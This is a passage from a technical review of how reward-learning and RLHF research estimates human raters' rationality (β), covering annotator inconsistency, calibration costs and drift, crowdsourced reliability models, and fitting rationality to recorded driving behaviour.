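These are extreme cases, but milder ones are common. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies, Ghafouri and colleagues looked at pairs of nearly identical exchanges that the same person had rated. The two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20% of the pairs. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, 29% of ratings of equivalent requests differed by more than 15 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a reactor's safety system and 0 to a reworded version of it.

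A researcher can replace the missing reward with an instruction, such as "choose the more helpful reply". But people may take "helpful" to mean informative, comforting or practical. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that someone who always applies her own meaning will look consistent, so asking her the same question twice won't reveal the misunderstanding.

Calibration on the target questions is therefore impossible, so it has to use similar questions that have an answer. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) asked people how similar two texts were, and included some pairs of identical texts. Such pairs help catch people who aren't reading, but provide little evidence of how well someone judges texts that differ.

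*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) came closer to the target task. Each crowdworker labelled 20 quotations on subjective matters, with two check questions mixed in. The researchers had no true answers, so they chose the check questions by how much other workers agreed on them. Two questions are too few to estimate β, since someone who guesses between two answers gets both right a quarter of the time. More questions of this kind would not solve the problem, because people agree most on easy questions, and a β measured on those will probably be too high for contested ones. In support of this, Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistencies persisted among annotators who passed attention checks and answered clear-cut items consistently.

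A better option might be to plant errors. The researcher takes a good reply, inserts a false statement, and checks whether people prefer the original. By making some errors harder to spot than others, she could also measure how β falls with difficulty. This would still measure β only for detecting false statements, not for judgements of taste or politics.

A researcher who gives consistent annotators more weight, without checking them against right answers, may unintentionally favour an opinion about harm instead of reliability. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of annotators rated requests 13 points less harmful on average than the other half, and removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. Part of the link between consistency and harm ratings may come from the scale, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little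 room to contradict herself.

### People out of reach, and calibration that costs too much

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, analyses 57,477 archived comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote on replies by language models. Researchers cannot now call these visitors back for a calibration test. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, note that the preference datasets open to researchers often lack reliable identifiers for the people who answered, and usually lack any record of their workload and breaks. Without identifiers, a researcher cannot tell which answers came from the same person, and so cannot estimate an individual β.

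The obvious substitute is to calibrate a sample of similar people and use their average, or to treat their results as a prior, as *RLHF-Blender* proposes. How well this works depends on how much people differ. Xing also examined an older experiment in which 25 people compared two tilted bars and picked the one closer to a target angle. The experimenters had set the angles, so they knew the right answer to every comparison except the ties, in which both bars were equally close to the target. The slope of each person's choices plays the role of β:

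| | Slope | Right answers when the bars differ by one step |
|---|---|---|
| Least reliable person | 0.45 | 61% |
| Everyone pooled | 1.14 | 76% |
| Most reliable person | 2.70 | 94% |

The participants made nearly 1,300 comparisons each on average, so chance explains little of this spread. Using the pooled value for the least reliable person would overestimate her β by a factor of 2.5. People might differ more or less than this when they compare chatbot replies, a task that requires more than good eyesight.

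Knowing who the archived annotators were would probably not help much. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological, psychological and behavioural variables explained almost nothing about how inconsistent a person was.

A self-driving car also cannot give a calibration task to a pedestrian it meets at a crossing, because it has only a few seconds to guess what she wants. Its designers can instead use such tasks to estimate the rationality of volunteers beforehand, and assume that hers is similar.

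When the person is available, whether calibration is worth the effort depends on how many answers she will give in the target task. Ghosal and colleagues used 20 calibration answers to interpret five target answers, so four fifths of the person's answers went to calibration. That is too much calibration for someone who will use the system once, but for an annotator who will give 1,000 answers, 20 more add only 2%.

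Many annotators give far fewer judgements. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked people to compare chatbot replies to their own past questions, with one reply drawing on personal information about them. After discarding poor data, the researchers had 821 judgements from 87 people, an average of fewer than ten each. Twenty calibration questions per person would have roughly tripled the work and still produced only imprecise estimates. Ghafouri and colleagues, discussing the same objection to their own checks, concede that testing everything is expensive. They suggest repeating a small share of the items, but call the minimum useful amount an open question.

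### Tests that are dangerous or change the person

To measure how reliably a passenger uses an emergency stop, a researcher has to show her drives that ought to be stopped, which on a real road would mean steering her towards a collision. Similarly, a hospital cannot deliberately mislead a physician about a patient to see how often he sticks with the first diagnosis. Horter and colleagues illustrate this error with heart failure mistaken for asthma.

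In such cases, calibration is too dangerous in the target setting but possible elsewhere. The passenger can sit in a simulator, and the physician can work through written cases with known diagnoses. But the simulator removes most of the fear along with the danger, and fear may be what makes people press the button too early or too late. MIND MELD and its successors ran entirely in simulators, so their results cannot show how much fear affects people's timing.

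Even when a calibration task is harmless, people may behave differently because they know they are being assessed. In *AI assessment changes human behavior* (2025), Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse found that people present themselves as more analytical when an AI system assesses them, because they believe it values analytical people. They studied candidate selection, where people have an obvious reason to make a good impression. A driver who thinks her car is assessing her driving may have a similar reason to drive unusually well, which would inflate the estimate of her β.

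Annotation projects can reduce this effect by hiding check questions among ordinary ones, as *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* did. Hiding the test works badly when the researcher assigns a reward, because the researcher has to announce the reward, which reveals that a test has begun. Preparing people for the test can also change their answers, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues showed when they trained participants to judge clips by a particular formula.

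Using the system may also change people's judgements. In one experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, 50 participants took a baseline test and then worked with a biased AI system they believed was another person. The share of items they classified as "more sad" rose from 50.5% in the first block to 55.28% in the last. The shift is small, but a calibration done before people start using the system would miss it.

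### Reliability that depends on the question

A person may be a good judge of some things and a poor judge of others. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, represent this by making β a function of the question. For two clips A and B,

$$P(A)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-\beta(A,B)\,(r_A-r_B)\big)}.$$

One experiment used four simulated teachers. Each teacher's β reached 1 in their field of expertise and fell along a bell curve outside it. PEBBLE, a standard program, learned from the teachers' comparisons to balance a pole on a cart and to make a simulated figure walk. In the walking task, it scored 259 on average when it sent each question to a random teacher and 890 when it sent each question to the teacher with the highest β for that question. The balancing score rose from 396 to 756, but with only five runs per method and large differences between runs, that gain is less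 than two standard errors.

Some questions fell outside every teacher's expertise, for example when the two clips belonged to different teachers' fields. Daniels-Koch and Freedman tried to avoid these by asking about pairs of similar clips. This raised the walking score slightly, to 950, but lowered the balancing score to 580, possibly because questions about similar clips are uninformative.

The experiment shows what a program can lose by treating all answers as equally reliable, but not how much real people's reliability varies, because the researchers chose the variation themselves. They also gave the program the true β for every teacher and question, which they acknowledge nobody would have for real people.

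A calibration task measures a person's rationality only for the kinds of question it contains. Suppose a driver has a β of 3 for judging motorway drives and 0.3 for judging how a car parks. If half the calibration questions are about each, and the two drives in each question always differ by 1 point, she will get about 76% right and her estimated β will be 1.17. That is less than half the correct value for motorway drives and almost four times the correct value for parking. The researcher can avoid this by estimating a separate β for each kind of question, but if each estimate takes 20 answers, ten kinds would take 200.

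More data from the target task doesn't correct the mistake, and Xing gives an example in which a learner still gets the ranking wrong. Suppose drives A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0, and people's β is 0.4 when they compare A with B, 0.2 for A with C, and 2 for B with C. They then prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time and B to C 88% of the time, so the majority is right about every pair. But if the learner assumes a single β, its best fit ranks B above A, however many answers it collects, because B beats C much more often than A does.

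People can split evenly between two options because the options are about equally good or because the difference between them is hidden, and Xing distinguishes these two kinds of hard comparison. If people split evenly because they miss a subtle but serious error in a chatbot's reply, a learner with a fixed β will infer that the error hardly matters.

Evidence that this happens with real people is less direct. Xing tested whether a single score per language model could explain how often each model beat each of the others in Chatbot Arena votes, and rejected this (p = 0.008), though the misfit was small. Reliability that varies between comparisons would produce such a result, but so would pooling voters with different tastes and questions on different subjects.

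Horter and colleagues cite a clearer case from psychology, the Linda problem. People read about a woman who was active in social causes as a student. Most then say she is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller, which is impossible. People do worse than guessing on this question, so no β of 0 or more describes them, even if they reason well about most other things.

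*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested how stable preferences are. Ten participants came back after three days and judged 75 pairs of replies again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply 68% of the time overall, 74% where they had originally called it much better, and 59% where they had called it slightly better. A constant β can explain this pattern, because the Boltzmann formula predicts more reversals when two replies are closer in value. With so few comparisons, the difference could also be due to chance.

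People answered more consistently in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, where no repeated rating changed by more than one point on a five-point scale. They were judging how similar two texts were, which may be easier to do consistently than deciding which reply they would prefer to receive.

### Reliability that changes over time

Practice can raise β from one block of questions to the next, as the economics experiments suggested. Over a long annotation project, the larger worry is that people become careless.

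Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, followed three students who labelled about 3,500 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, as positive, negative or neutral. Agreement between the students, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. Two of the three also gave increasingly long runs of the same label, which suggests that they had stopped thinking about each tweet. Tweet length made almost no difference, and the students had sped up well before agreement dropped.

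Timing was the best predictor of agreement. When all three students labelled a tweet within a minute of each other, agreement was 0.98, and when more than a day separated them, it was 0.65. Abdulmumin and colleagues connect the spread in the later batches with deadlines and exams. But students who label the same tweet within the same minute may be sitting together, so some of the early agreement could come from talking. Either way, agreement does not measure accuracy, so the decline is a warning about drift but cannot be converted into a change in β.

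*Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) reports that annotation quality also declines within a session, by 0.08 an hour for people choosing between two replies. That group had only five annotators, so the 0.08 figure is unreliable.

If people only become noisier, repeated calibration can track the change. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits against this kind of drift. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that prolonged stress, for instance from weeks of screening disturbing material, may also change what annotators prefer, and that people who work under the same conditions may change in the same direction. Re-estimating β would not correct for this, because the reward itself would have changed, and averaging over annotators would not remove a shift they share. They present this as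 a hypothesis and have not tested it. Most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation, and little of it concerns people who compare replies.

### The conditions compared

In the last column, "experiment" means that researchers have shown that the condition occurs in people. None of these studies measured how much regret the condition would add to a system that relied on a calibrated β.

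| Condition | Assumption that fails | Effect on calibration | Remaining option | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other aims, habits or reflexes | The person adopts the assigned reward | Misleading; impossible for reflexes with nothing at stake | Real stakes; estimate the other aim along with β | Experiment for other aims; argument for habits and reflexes |
| Open-ended or contested questions | The researcher knows the right answer | Impossible on the target questions | Check questions or planted errors | Analysis of existing ratings |
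| Archived data, passing strangers | The researcher can test the person | Impossible for the individual | Calibrate a similar sample | Argument; experiment shows that people differ |
| Few answers per person | The estimate is worth its cost | Costly | Calibrate a sample, or ask a few questions | Argument |
| Dangerous target task | The test can take place in the target setting | Impossible there | Simulator or written cases | Argument |
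| Testing or using the system changes people | People behave the same before, during and after | Misleading | Hidden check questions; calibrate again later | Experiment, in other settings |
| Reliability varies by question | One β fits every question | Misleading with one β, costly with many | A separate β for each kind of question | Simulation and mathematics; indirect evidence from people |
| Fatigue, practice or stress | β and the reward stay constant | Misleading if done once, costly if repeated | Short, regular checks | Experiment for practice; observation for fatigue; argument for stress |

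## Estimating rationality without an assigned reward

Choices alone cannot separate β from the size of the reward, so a researcher who cannot assign a reward must make another assumption to estimate β, and the estimate is only as good as that assumption. The researcher can limit how large the rewards are allowed to be, compare people with each other, use money as a unit, or write down a reward function and assume it is correct.

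### Averaging over possible rewards

Ghosal and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that a program could fit β to ordinary feedback by averaging over the unknown reward. For each β, the program would compute how probable the person's answers are under every candidate reward. It would then average these probabilities, giving more weight to candidates that seemed plausible beforehand, and keep the β with the highest average:

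$$\hat\beta=\arg\max_\beta \sum_r P(r)\,P(\text{answers}\mid r,\beta).$$

This works only if the candidate rewards have a fixed or limited size. Suppose the unknown reward assigns one value to red tiles and another to blue tiles, and the squares of these values must add up to 1. A person picks red over a worthless grey tile 90% of the time, and blue over grey 75% of the time. So β times the value of red is ln 9, or 2.20, and β times the value of blue is ln 3, or 1.10. The squares add up to 1 only if β is 2.46, which makes red worth 0.89 and blue 0.45. If she had chosen only between red and grey, β could be anything from 2.20 up, because red cannot be worth more than 1.

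Averaging also makes a program less likely to mistake random answers for preferences. Suppose a person answers each of the two questions ten times by guessing. A program that looks for the single best combination of reward and β treats any imbalance in her answers as a preference. It gives the correct β of 0 only if she splits her answers evenly on both questions, which has a 6% chance, and its estimates average about 0.9. A program that averages over all directions of the reward gives a β of 0 about 74% of the time, because few directions fit the imbalance well.

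One advantage of this approach over a calibration task is that it estimates β from the target task itself. For the earlier participant who cared half as much about her own preferences as about the assigned reward, it would have given the correct β of 1 instead of the calibrated 2.

But the observer then has to infer both β and the reward from the same answers. The simulated observer of Ghosal and colleagues had five answers in the target task, which are hardly enough to estimate even one of them. The method also can't detect a systematic bias. An optimist who keeps taking a bad shortcut will appear to like shortcuts, because without an assigned reward the observer can't tell that she was trying to do something else.

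### Several people answering the same questions

In *Relatively Rational*, Yamagata, Oberkofler and colleagues (2024) replace the known reward with the assumption that several people share one. They show that the ratios between people's βs can then be found without calibration data. Kaufmann, a co-author, had called a calibration reward necessary in an earlier survey. The two claims are compatible because the ratios don't determine the βs' common scale.

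Suppose Ann and Ben answer the same question many times, and the better option is worth *g* more to both of them. Ann picks it 90% of the time and Ben 70%. The Boltzmann formula gives

$$\beta_{\text{Ann}}\,g=\ln\frac{0.9}{0.1}=2.20,\qquad \beta_{\text{Ben}}\,g=\ln\frac{0.7}{0.3}=0.85,\qquad \frac{\beta_{\text{Ann}}}{\beta_{\text{Ben}}}\approx 2.6.$$

The unknown *g* cancels, so one answer from Ann is worth about 2.6 answers from Ben, whatever the reward is. The ratio should also be the same for every question, which the researcher can check. On a question with half the gap, Ann should be right 75% of the time and Ben 60%. If Ben is right only 50% of the time on that question, either the two don't share a reward or the Boltzmann formula is wrong for one of them.

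Estimating the ratio precisely takes a lot of data. With 20 answers from each person, its standard error is roughly 1.7, and with 200 from each it is still about 0.5. But a researcher who can calibrate Ann and has both people's answers to the same questions can use the ratio to estimate Ben's β without calibrating him.

Ignoring the difference between people's βs distorts the estimated reward. Suppose Ann compares X with Y, Ben compares Y with Z, and the true gap in each pair is 1 point. A learner that assumes Ann and Ben have equal βs will estimate the first gap to be 2.6 times as large as the second. It will then rank a coin toss between X and Z above getting Y for certain, although the two are worth the same. Yamagata and colleagues report that modelling the difference improved results in a test where programs learned to act from several people's advice.

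Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, apply the same idea to crowdsourcing, where many workers each compare some of the items. Their program alternates between estimating every worker's β from the current rewards and estimating the rewards from the current βs. After each round it rescales the rewards to a standard size and adjusts the βs to match. The update for worker *s* is

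$$\beta_s=\frac{\sum_i d_i}{2\sum_i \kappa_i d_i^2},\qquad \kappa_i=\frac{\tanh(\eta_i/2)}{2\eta_i},\qquad \eta_i=\beta_s^{\text{old}}\,d_i.$$

Here $d_i$ is how much better the option she chose in comparison *i* seems to be than the one she rejected, and it is negative if she seems to have chosen the worse one. Suppose she chose the option that seems better by 1 point in 15 comparisons and the one that seems worse by 1 point in 5. Starting from a β of 1, the formula gives 1.08 and then 1.10, which is ln 3 to two decimal places. A calibration task with known rewards would have given the same value, but here the program also has to keep revising the gaps $d_i$.

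Shejole and colleagues allow β to be negative, so that if a worker deliberately picks the worse option, the program can reverse the worker's answers and still use them. This brings back the mirror image from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because flipping the sign of every reward and every β leaves the fit unchanged. The researcher therefore has to assume that the workers as a group are right more often than wrong. They prove that the fit never gets worse from one round to the next, though the program may settle on a solution that isn't the best. They report that their method beat several others on real and synthetic data, particularly when many workers were guessing or sabotaging the task.

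All these methods go wrong when people want different things. Suppose ten people compare dishes and one of them is vegetarian. She reliably chooses lentils over steak and the others reliably do the opposite, so the program gives her a negative β and counts her choice of lentils as evidence that steak is better. Even if everyone ranks the dishes alike, a person who cares less about food will look less rational.

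Shared mistakes are just as damaging. In the Linda problem, the program would treat the popular but impossible answer as the better one and assign the lowest βs to the few people who know some statistics. Bugakova and colleagues' 2019 model allows for some biases of this kind, such as a tendency to pick whatever is in a certain place on the screen, but the researcher has to know beforehand which features should be irrelevant.

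### Error rates without a β

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, solved a related problem long before reward learning existed. They estimated the error rates of doctors who had classified patients by their fitness for an anaesthetic, when nobody knew the correct classes. Their method starts with something like a majority vote on each patient. It estimates each doctor's error rates as if the vote were right, uses these rates to reweight the doctors' opinions, and repeats both steps until the answers stop changing.

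A simple case shows how agreement alone can reveal accuracy. Suppose three annotators answer yes-or-no questions, each is equally accurate on both kinds of question, and they err independently. If annotators *i* and *j* are right with probabilities $p_i$ and $p_j$ and agree with probability $a_{ij}$, then

$$2a_{ij}-1=(2p_i-1)(2p_j-1).$$

Suppose the first two annotators agree on 74% of questions, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. The three products are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives 0.64 for the square of $2p_1-1$, so the first annotator is right 90% of the time, and the second and third are right 80% and 70% of the time. This calculation requires no known correct answers, but it again assumes that the annotators are right more often than wrong.

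Because each answer is either right or wrong, with no scale to determine, Dawid and Skene's method gives actual error rates, whereas Yamagata and colleagues get only ratios. It also captures the direction of each annotator's errors, such as a doctor's tendency to rate patients as healthier than they are. However, it assumes that an annotator is equally accurate on every item of a given class, whereas the Boltzmann formula predicts more errors when the options are nearly equal.

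The weak point of this method is its assumption that annotators make errors independently. If the first two annotators share some misconceptions and therefore agree on 80% of questions instead of 74%, the same calculation puts them at 95% and 84%, and lowers the third to 68%. If the students who labelled tweets in Setswana agreed partly because they were talking to each other, a method based on agreement would have overrated them.

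### Questions with agreed answers

Shejole and colleagues write that many annotation platforms use a simpler method by default, testing workers on a gold standard, a set of questions whose answers the platform already regards as settled. They object that such a set often doesn't exist and that paying workers to answer it is costly. Crowd-BT, an earlier model of worker reliability, needed a gold standard to get started.

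Gold questions are a calibration task that uses agreement among experts or other workers in place of an assigned reward. They establish which answer is better but, unlike an assigned reward, not by how much. If a worker gets 95% of them right, the product of β and the average reward gap between the answers is about 2.9, so β can't be determined until someone chooses a value for the gap.

The size of the gap matters because the questions experts agree on tend to be easier. If the gaps in the gold questions are four times as large as those in the real work, the worker's 2.9 shrinks to about 0.74, and she will be right on only 68% of the real comparisons. A platform could allow for this by including questions on which only a moderate majority of experts agree, and measuring how her accuracy falls as agreement falls.

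In methods that compare people, a few gold questions would show whether the majority is right, and so whether a worker with a negative β is a saboteur or the only one who knows the subject. Gold questions cannot do this for matters of taste.

### Whether choices are consistent

If nobody knows the right answer, a researcher can still check whether a person contradicts herself. The simplest test is to repeat a question. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 68% of repeated judgements agreed. If the reward gap between the two replies was the same in every pair and the second answer did not depend on the first, each person picked her favoured reply 80% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. β times the gap is then about 1.4. This agreement rate doesn't show whether the favoured reply was the one she would want on reflection.

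Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, used a more thorough test with over 1,000 Dutch adults. Each participant divided a budget between two accounts 25 times, knowing that a coin toss would decide which account paid out. The exchange rate between the accounts varied between choices. The researchers then checked whether each participant's choices were consistent with some stable preference, without assuming which one.

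For example, suppose a participant chooses plan A when she could have bought plan B and kept 10% of her budget. Later she chooses B when she could have bought A and kept 5%. No stable preference for more money explains both choices. The researchers scored such cases by how much they would have to shrink the budgets to remove every contradiction. Here a cut of just over 5% makes A unaffordable the second time, so the score is 0.95. A perfectly consistent person scores 1, and the average in the experiment was about 0.88. Choi and colleagues found that people whose scores were one standard deviation higher had 15 to 19% more household wealth, so the score seems to measure something that matters outside the laboratory.

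A consistently biased person passes this test. Suppose a participant believes the left-hand account is lucky and always puts everything there. When the left account is more expensive, she gets a smaller payoff than the right account would have given her at the same odds. Yet she scores a perfect 1, because her choices fit a stable preference for money in the left account. The short-sighted driver who brakes late at every light passes for the same reason, and so would Armstrong and Mindermann's person who pursues the opposite of what she wants.

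Choi and colleagues knew of this problem and added a stricter test that treats the two accounts as interchangeable. The participant with the lucky account fails it. But they could add this test only because they knew the accounts were equally likely to pay, and so knew something about what a sensible person would want. Two drives or two chatbot replies usually have no such symmetry. Checking for consistency can therefore detect random error, but it sets only an upper limit on how well a person pursues her aims.

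### Money as a common unit

*Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (Landolt, Maddux et al., 2026) requires people's costs in money, which gives β a natural unit. Its example is an electricity grid that pays households to shift their heating or laundry. The operator wants to choose the households that mind least, but each household has a reason to exaggerate how much it minds.

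The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism removes that reason. It chooses the plan with the lowest total cost and pays each household the amount by which its participation lowers the cost to everyone else. Suppose the grid needs one household to postpone its laundry, which would cost three households €3, €5 and €8 respectively. The operator picks the first and pays it €5, because the second would otherwise have borne a cost of €5. If the first household claims a cost of €4, it still gets €5. If it claims €6, it loses the job and the €2 it would have gained.

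Households find it hard to state such costs, so Landolt and colleagues let them compare plans instead and infer the costs with the Boltzmann formula. In the main part of the paper they assume that β is known and set it to 1. An appendix drops this assumption. Comparisons between plans with equal payments reveal β times the costs. The operator then offers the same plan twice with different payments, and the costs cancel:

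$$P(\text{higher payment})=\frac{1}{1+\exp(-\beta\,\Delta p)}.$$

Because the difference in payment, Δp, is a known number of euros, the answers give β per euro. Dividing the first set of estimates by this value converts them into costs in euros. Landolt and colleagues prove that the mechanism keeps its good properties, with errors that grow as β falls, but they do not report testing this step with people.

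The procedure does involve a known reward. The household has its own preferences about laundry, but the two offers differ only in a payment that the operator sets, as in Smith's induced value theory. The procedure works for anyone who wants money, assuming each extra euro is worth the same to them as the last.

A more serious problem is that almost nobody would choose €1 over €2 for the same laundry schedule. The estimated β would be enormous or infinite, and would reflect only how often people press the wrong button. The hard part for people is judging how inconvenient a schedule would be, which they don't have to do when the two schedules are identical. The operator would then divide by a β that is far too high and underestimate everyone's costs.

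Landolt and colleagues say that any pair of plans would work in principle, and that they chose identical ones to simplify the analysis. Different plans would be better in practice, because β would then come from the same hard judgements that the operator needs to interpret. Suppose a household picks plan A over plan B 73% of the time when both pay the same, and 27% of the time when B pays €2 more. The log-odds fall from 1 to −1, so β is 1 per euro and A is less inconvenient by €1.

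Even then, β per euro reflects how much a household values a euro as well as how rational it is. A rich household may respond weakly to an extra euro and so have a low β, even if it chooses carefully. The estimates still give the operator the costs in euros it wants, but they would mislead a researcher who wanted to know which household judges better.

### Fitting λ to recorded behaviour

People who cannot be given calibration tasks still leave records of their behaviour, and traffic data contain many such records. In *EvoQRE*, Pham, Tran and colleagues (2026) modelled traffic as a quantal response equilibrium and fitted λ to Waymo recordings of human drivers. For each of seven values of λ from 1 to 20, they trained simulated drivers until their behaviour settled, then calculated the probability of the real drivers' movements under the simulation. They refined the best value with further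 runs.

The average was 7.2, with a standard deviation of 2.8 across traffic situations. Highway merging gave about 9.1, and unprotected left turns, in which a driver has to cross oncoming traffic, gave about 5.4. Pham and colleagues interpret this as higher rationality in merging, which is plausible because a driver turning left has to judge several approaching cars quickly.

But these values of λ have meaning only relative to a reward function, and Pham and colleagues never state which one they used, saying only that its values are bounded. Nobody assigned this function to the drivers, so it must be the researchers' own account of what drivers want. If it exaggerates the stakes of left turns relative to merging by a factor of 1.7, perhaps by penalising narrow gaps more than drivers mind them, then equally rational drivers would produce exactly these two values. If it leaves out a motive,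 such as pressure from a queue behind, everything drivers did for that reason would count as noise.

The data also provide rather little information about λ. With all situations pooled, the simulation predicted human movements best at a λ of 10, scoring 2.81 bits per action (lower is better), compared with 2.85 at a λ of 5 and 2.88 at 15. These differences are not much larger than the variation of 0.04 between training runs of the main model. Using a separate λ for each situation improved the score by 6%, but Pham and colleagues compared this with a fixed λ of 10 rather than with their own average of 7.2. The preprint has question marks in place of some references, which suggests it is an unfinished draft.

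Whether λ measures rationality may not matter for making simulated traffic look real, but it matters more for testing self-driving cars. With a λ of 2, vehicles came within three seconds of a collision in 34% of the simulated scenes, compared with 8% at a λ of 15. If a researcher mistakes a poor reward function for human carelessness, the car will face more reckless traffic in the simulator than on the road.

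Researchers could separate the two explanations by bringing some drivers into a simulator, assigning them the same reward for merging and turning left, and checking whether the difference in λ remains. That would be a calibration task, but a small sample of volunteers could do it on behalf of everyone in the recordings.

### Predicting which answers to trust

Some researchers estimate reliability from the answer itself instead of from the person's record. Horter and colleagues ask a language model how likely it is that a cognitive bias influenced a given choice. If $D$ is the model's estimate, the comparison gets

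$$\beta=\frac{1}{1+\exp(-k(\theta-D))}.$$

The threshold θ sets how likely a choice must be to reflect bias before it loses weight, and *k* sets how abruptly this happens. With θ = 0.5 and *k* = 10, for example, a choice with a 10% chance of bias gets a β of 0.98, and one with a 90% chance gets 0.02. The chance of bias is estimated for the option the person chose, not for the question, so an answer that avoids the trap in the Linda problem keeps nearly full weight.

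Horter and colleagues tested this on two collections of questions designed to trigger biases, one with 205 questions and the other with about 29,000. They paired each question's correct answer with a typical biased one and, without asking any people for their preferences, marked the biased answer as preferred in a fixed share of cases. They then trained a reward model on the pairs and used it to train a language model. The table gives the share of correct answers on the larger collection.

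| Biased choices for each correct one | β fixed at 1 | β varied by comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Before this training, the language model answered 42.4% of questions correctly. On the smaller collection, with three biased choices for each correct one, varying β led to 49.2% correct answers, while fixed values led to about 10%. The improvement over the untrained model was not statistically significant because the test had only 21 questions.

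The pattern follows from simple algebra. With three biased choices for each correct one, the learned reward favours the correct answer only if the correct choice has more than three times the β of the biased ones. With five biased choices, its β must be more than five times as high. A fixed β is the same for every choice, so it can't meet this condition. At a ratio of three to one, all the fixed values Horter and colleagues tried, from 0.1 to 1, failed about equally.

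The method depends on how well the language model recognises each bias. On the larger collection, the model picked out the more biased answer 82% of the time. For the 21 biases where it did so more than 85% of the time, the share of correct answers rose by over 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β. For the four biases where the model was close to guessing, the share barely rose.

This method still uses known answers. Horter and colleagues chose the values of *k* and θ that best separated correct from biased choices. They also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to detect where the language model's judgement was systematically backwards, and reversed it in those cases. The network in Schrum's coaching experiments also needed calibration data.

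The experiment shows that a good judge can filter out bad answers, but not that the filtered answers recover what people want. Three quarters of the simulated preferences were wrong, while the language model correctly identified the biased answer at least 82% of the time. A system that ignored the preferences and followed the language model would therefore have done well too.

On questions of taste or values, a person may sincerely prefer an option that the language model labels as biased. Horter and colleagues acknowledge this danger of paternalism, and reply that they intervene only where long-standing psychological research has shown people to be less rational. This reply is convincing for errors in judging probability, such as those in the Linda problem, but weaker for reluctance to abandon a project after investing in it, which can be a fallacy or a matter of loyalty.

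### Choosing a low β on purpose

If none of these assumptions is credible, Ghosal and colleagues advise choosing a β that is probably too low. Data from similar people can suggest a value. In the experiment with tilted bars, a researcher who used the lowest slope, 0.45, for everyone would not overestimate anyone's β. But to decide between two opposite rewards, the system would need six times as many answers from the most reliable person, whose slope was 2.70, as it would if it used that person's own slope.

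Underestimating β can also make the system choose less informative questions. In the earlier example with 20 tiles, if the system assumes a β of 0.5 for someone whose β is 5, it asks for a comparison, which yields at most 0.47 bits, when a free choice could have yielded 1.65 bits.

Setting β too low can also harm the person. Suppose a car has to decide whether its passenger values a gentle stop 1 point more than a hard one or 1 point less, and the time lost in a gentle stop counts as half a point against it. She asks for a gentle stop three times out of three. With a β of 1, the car estimates that the gentle stop is worth 0.9 points more to her, and stops gently. With a β of 0.1, it estimates only 0.15 points, which is less than the half point for lost time, so it brakes hard. A system that assumes a β this low will tend to override people whenever their wishes compete with something else.
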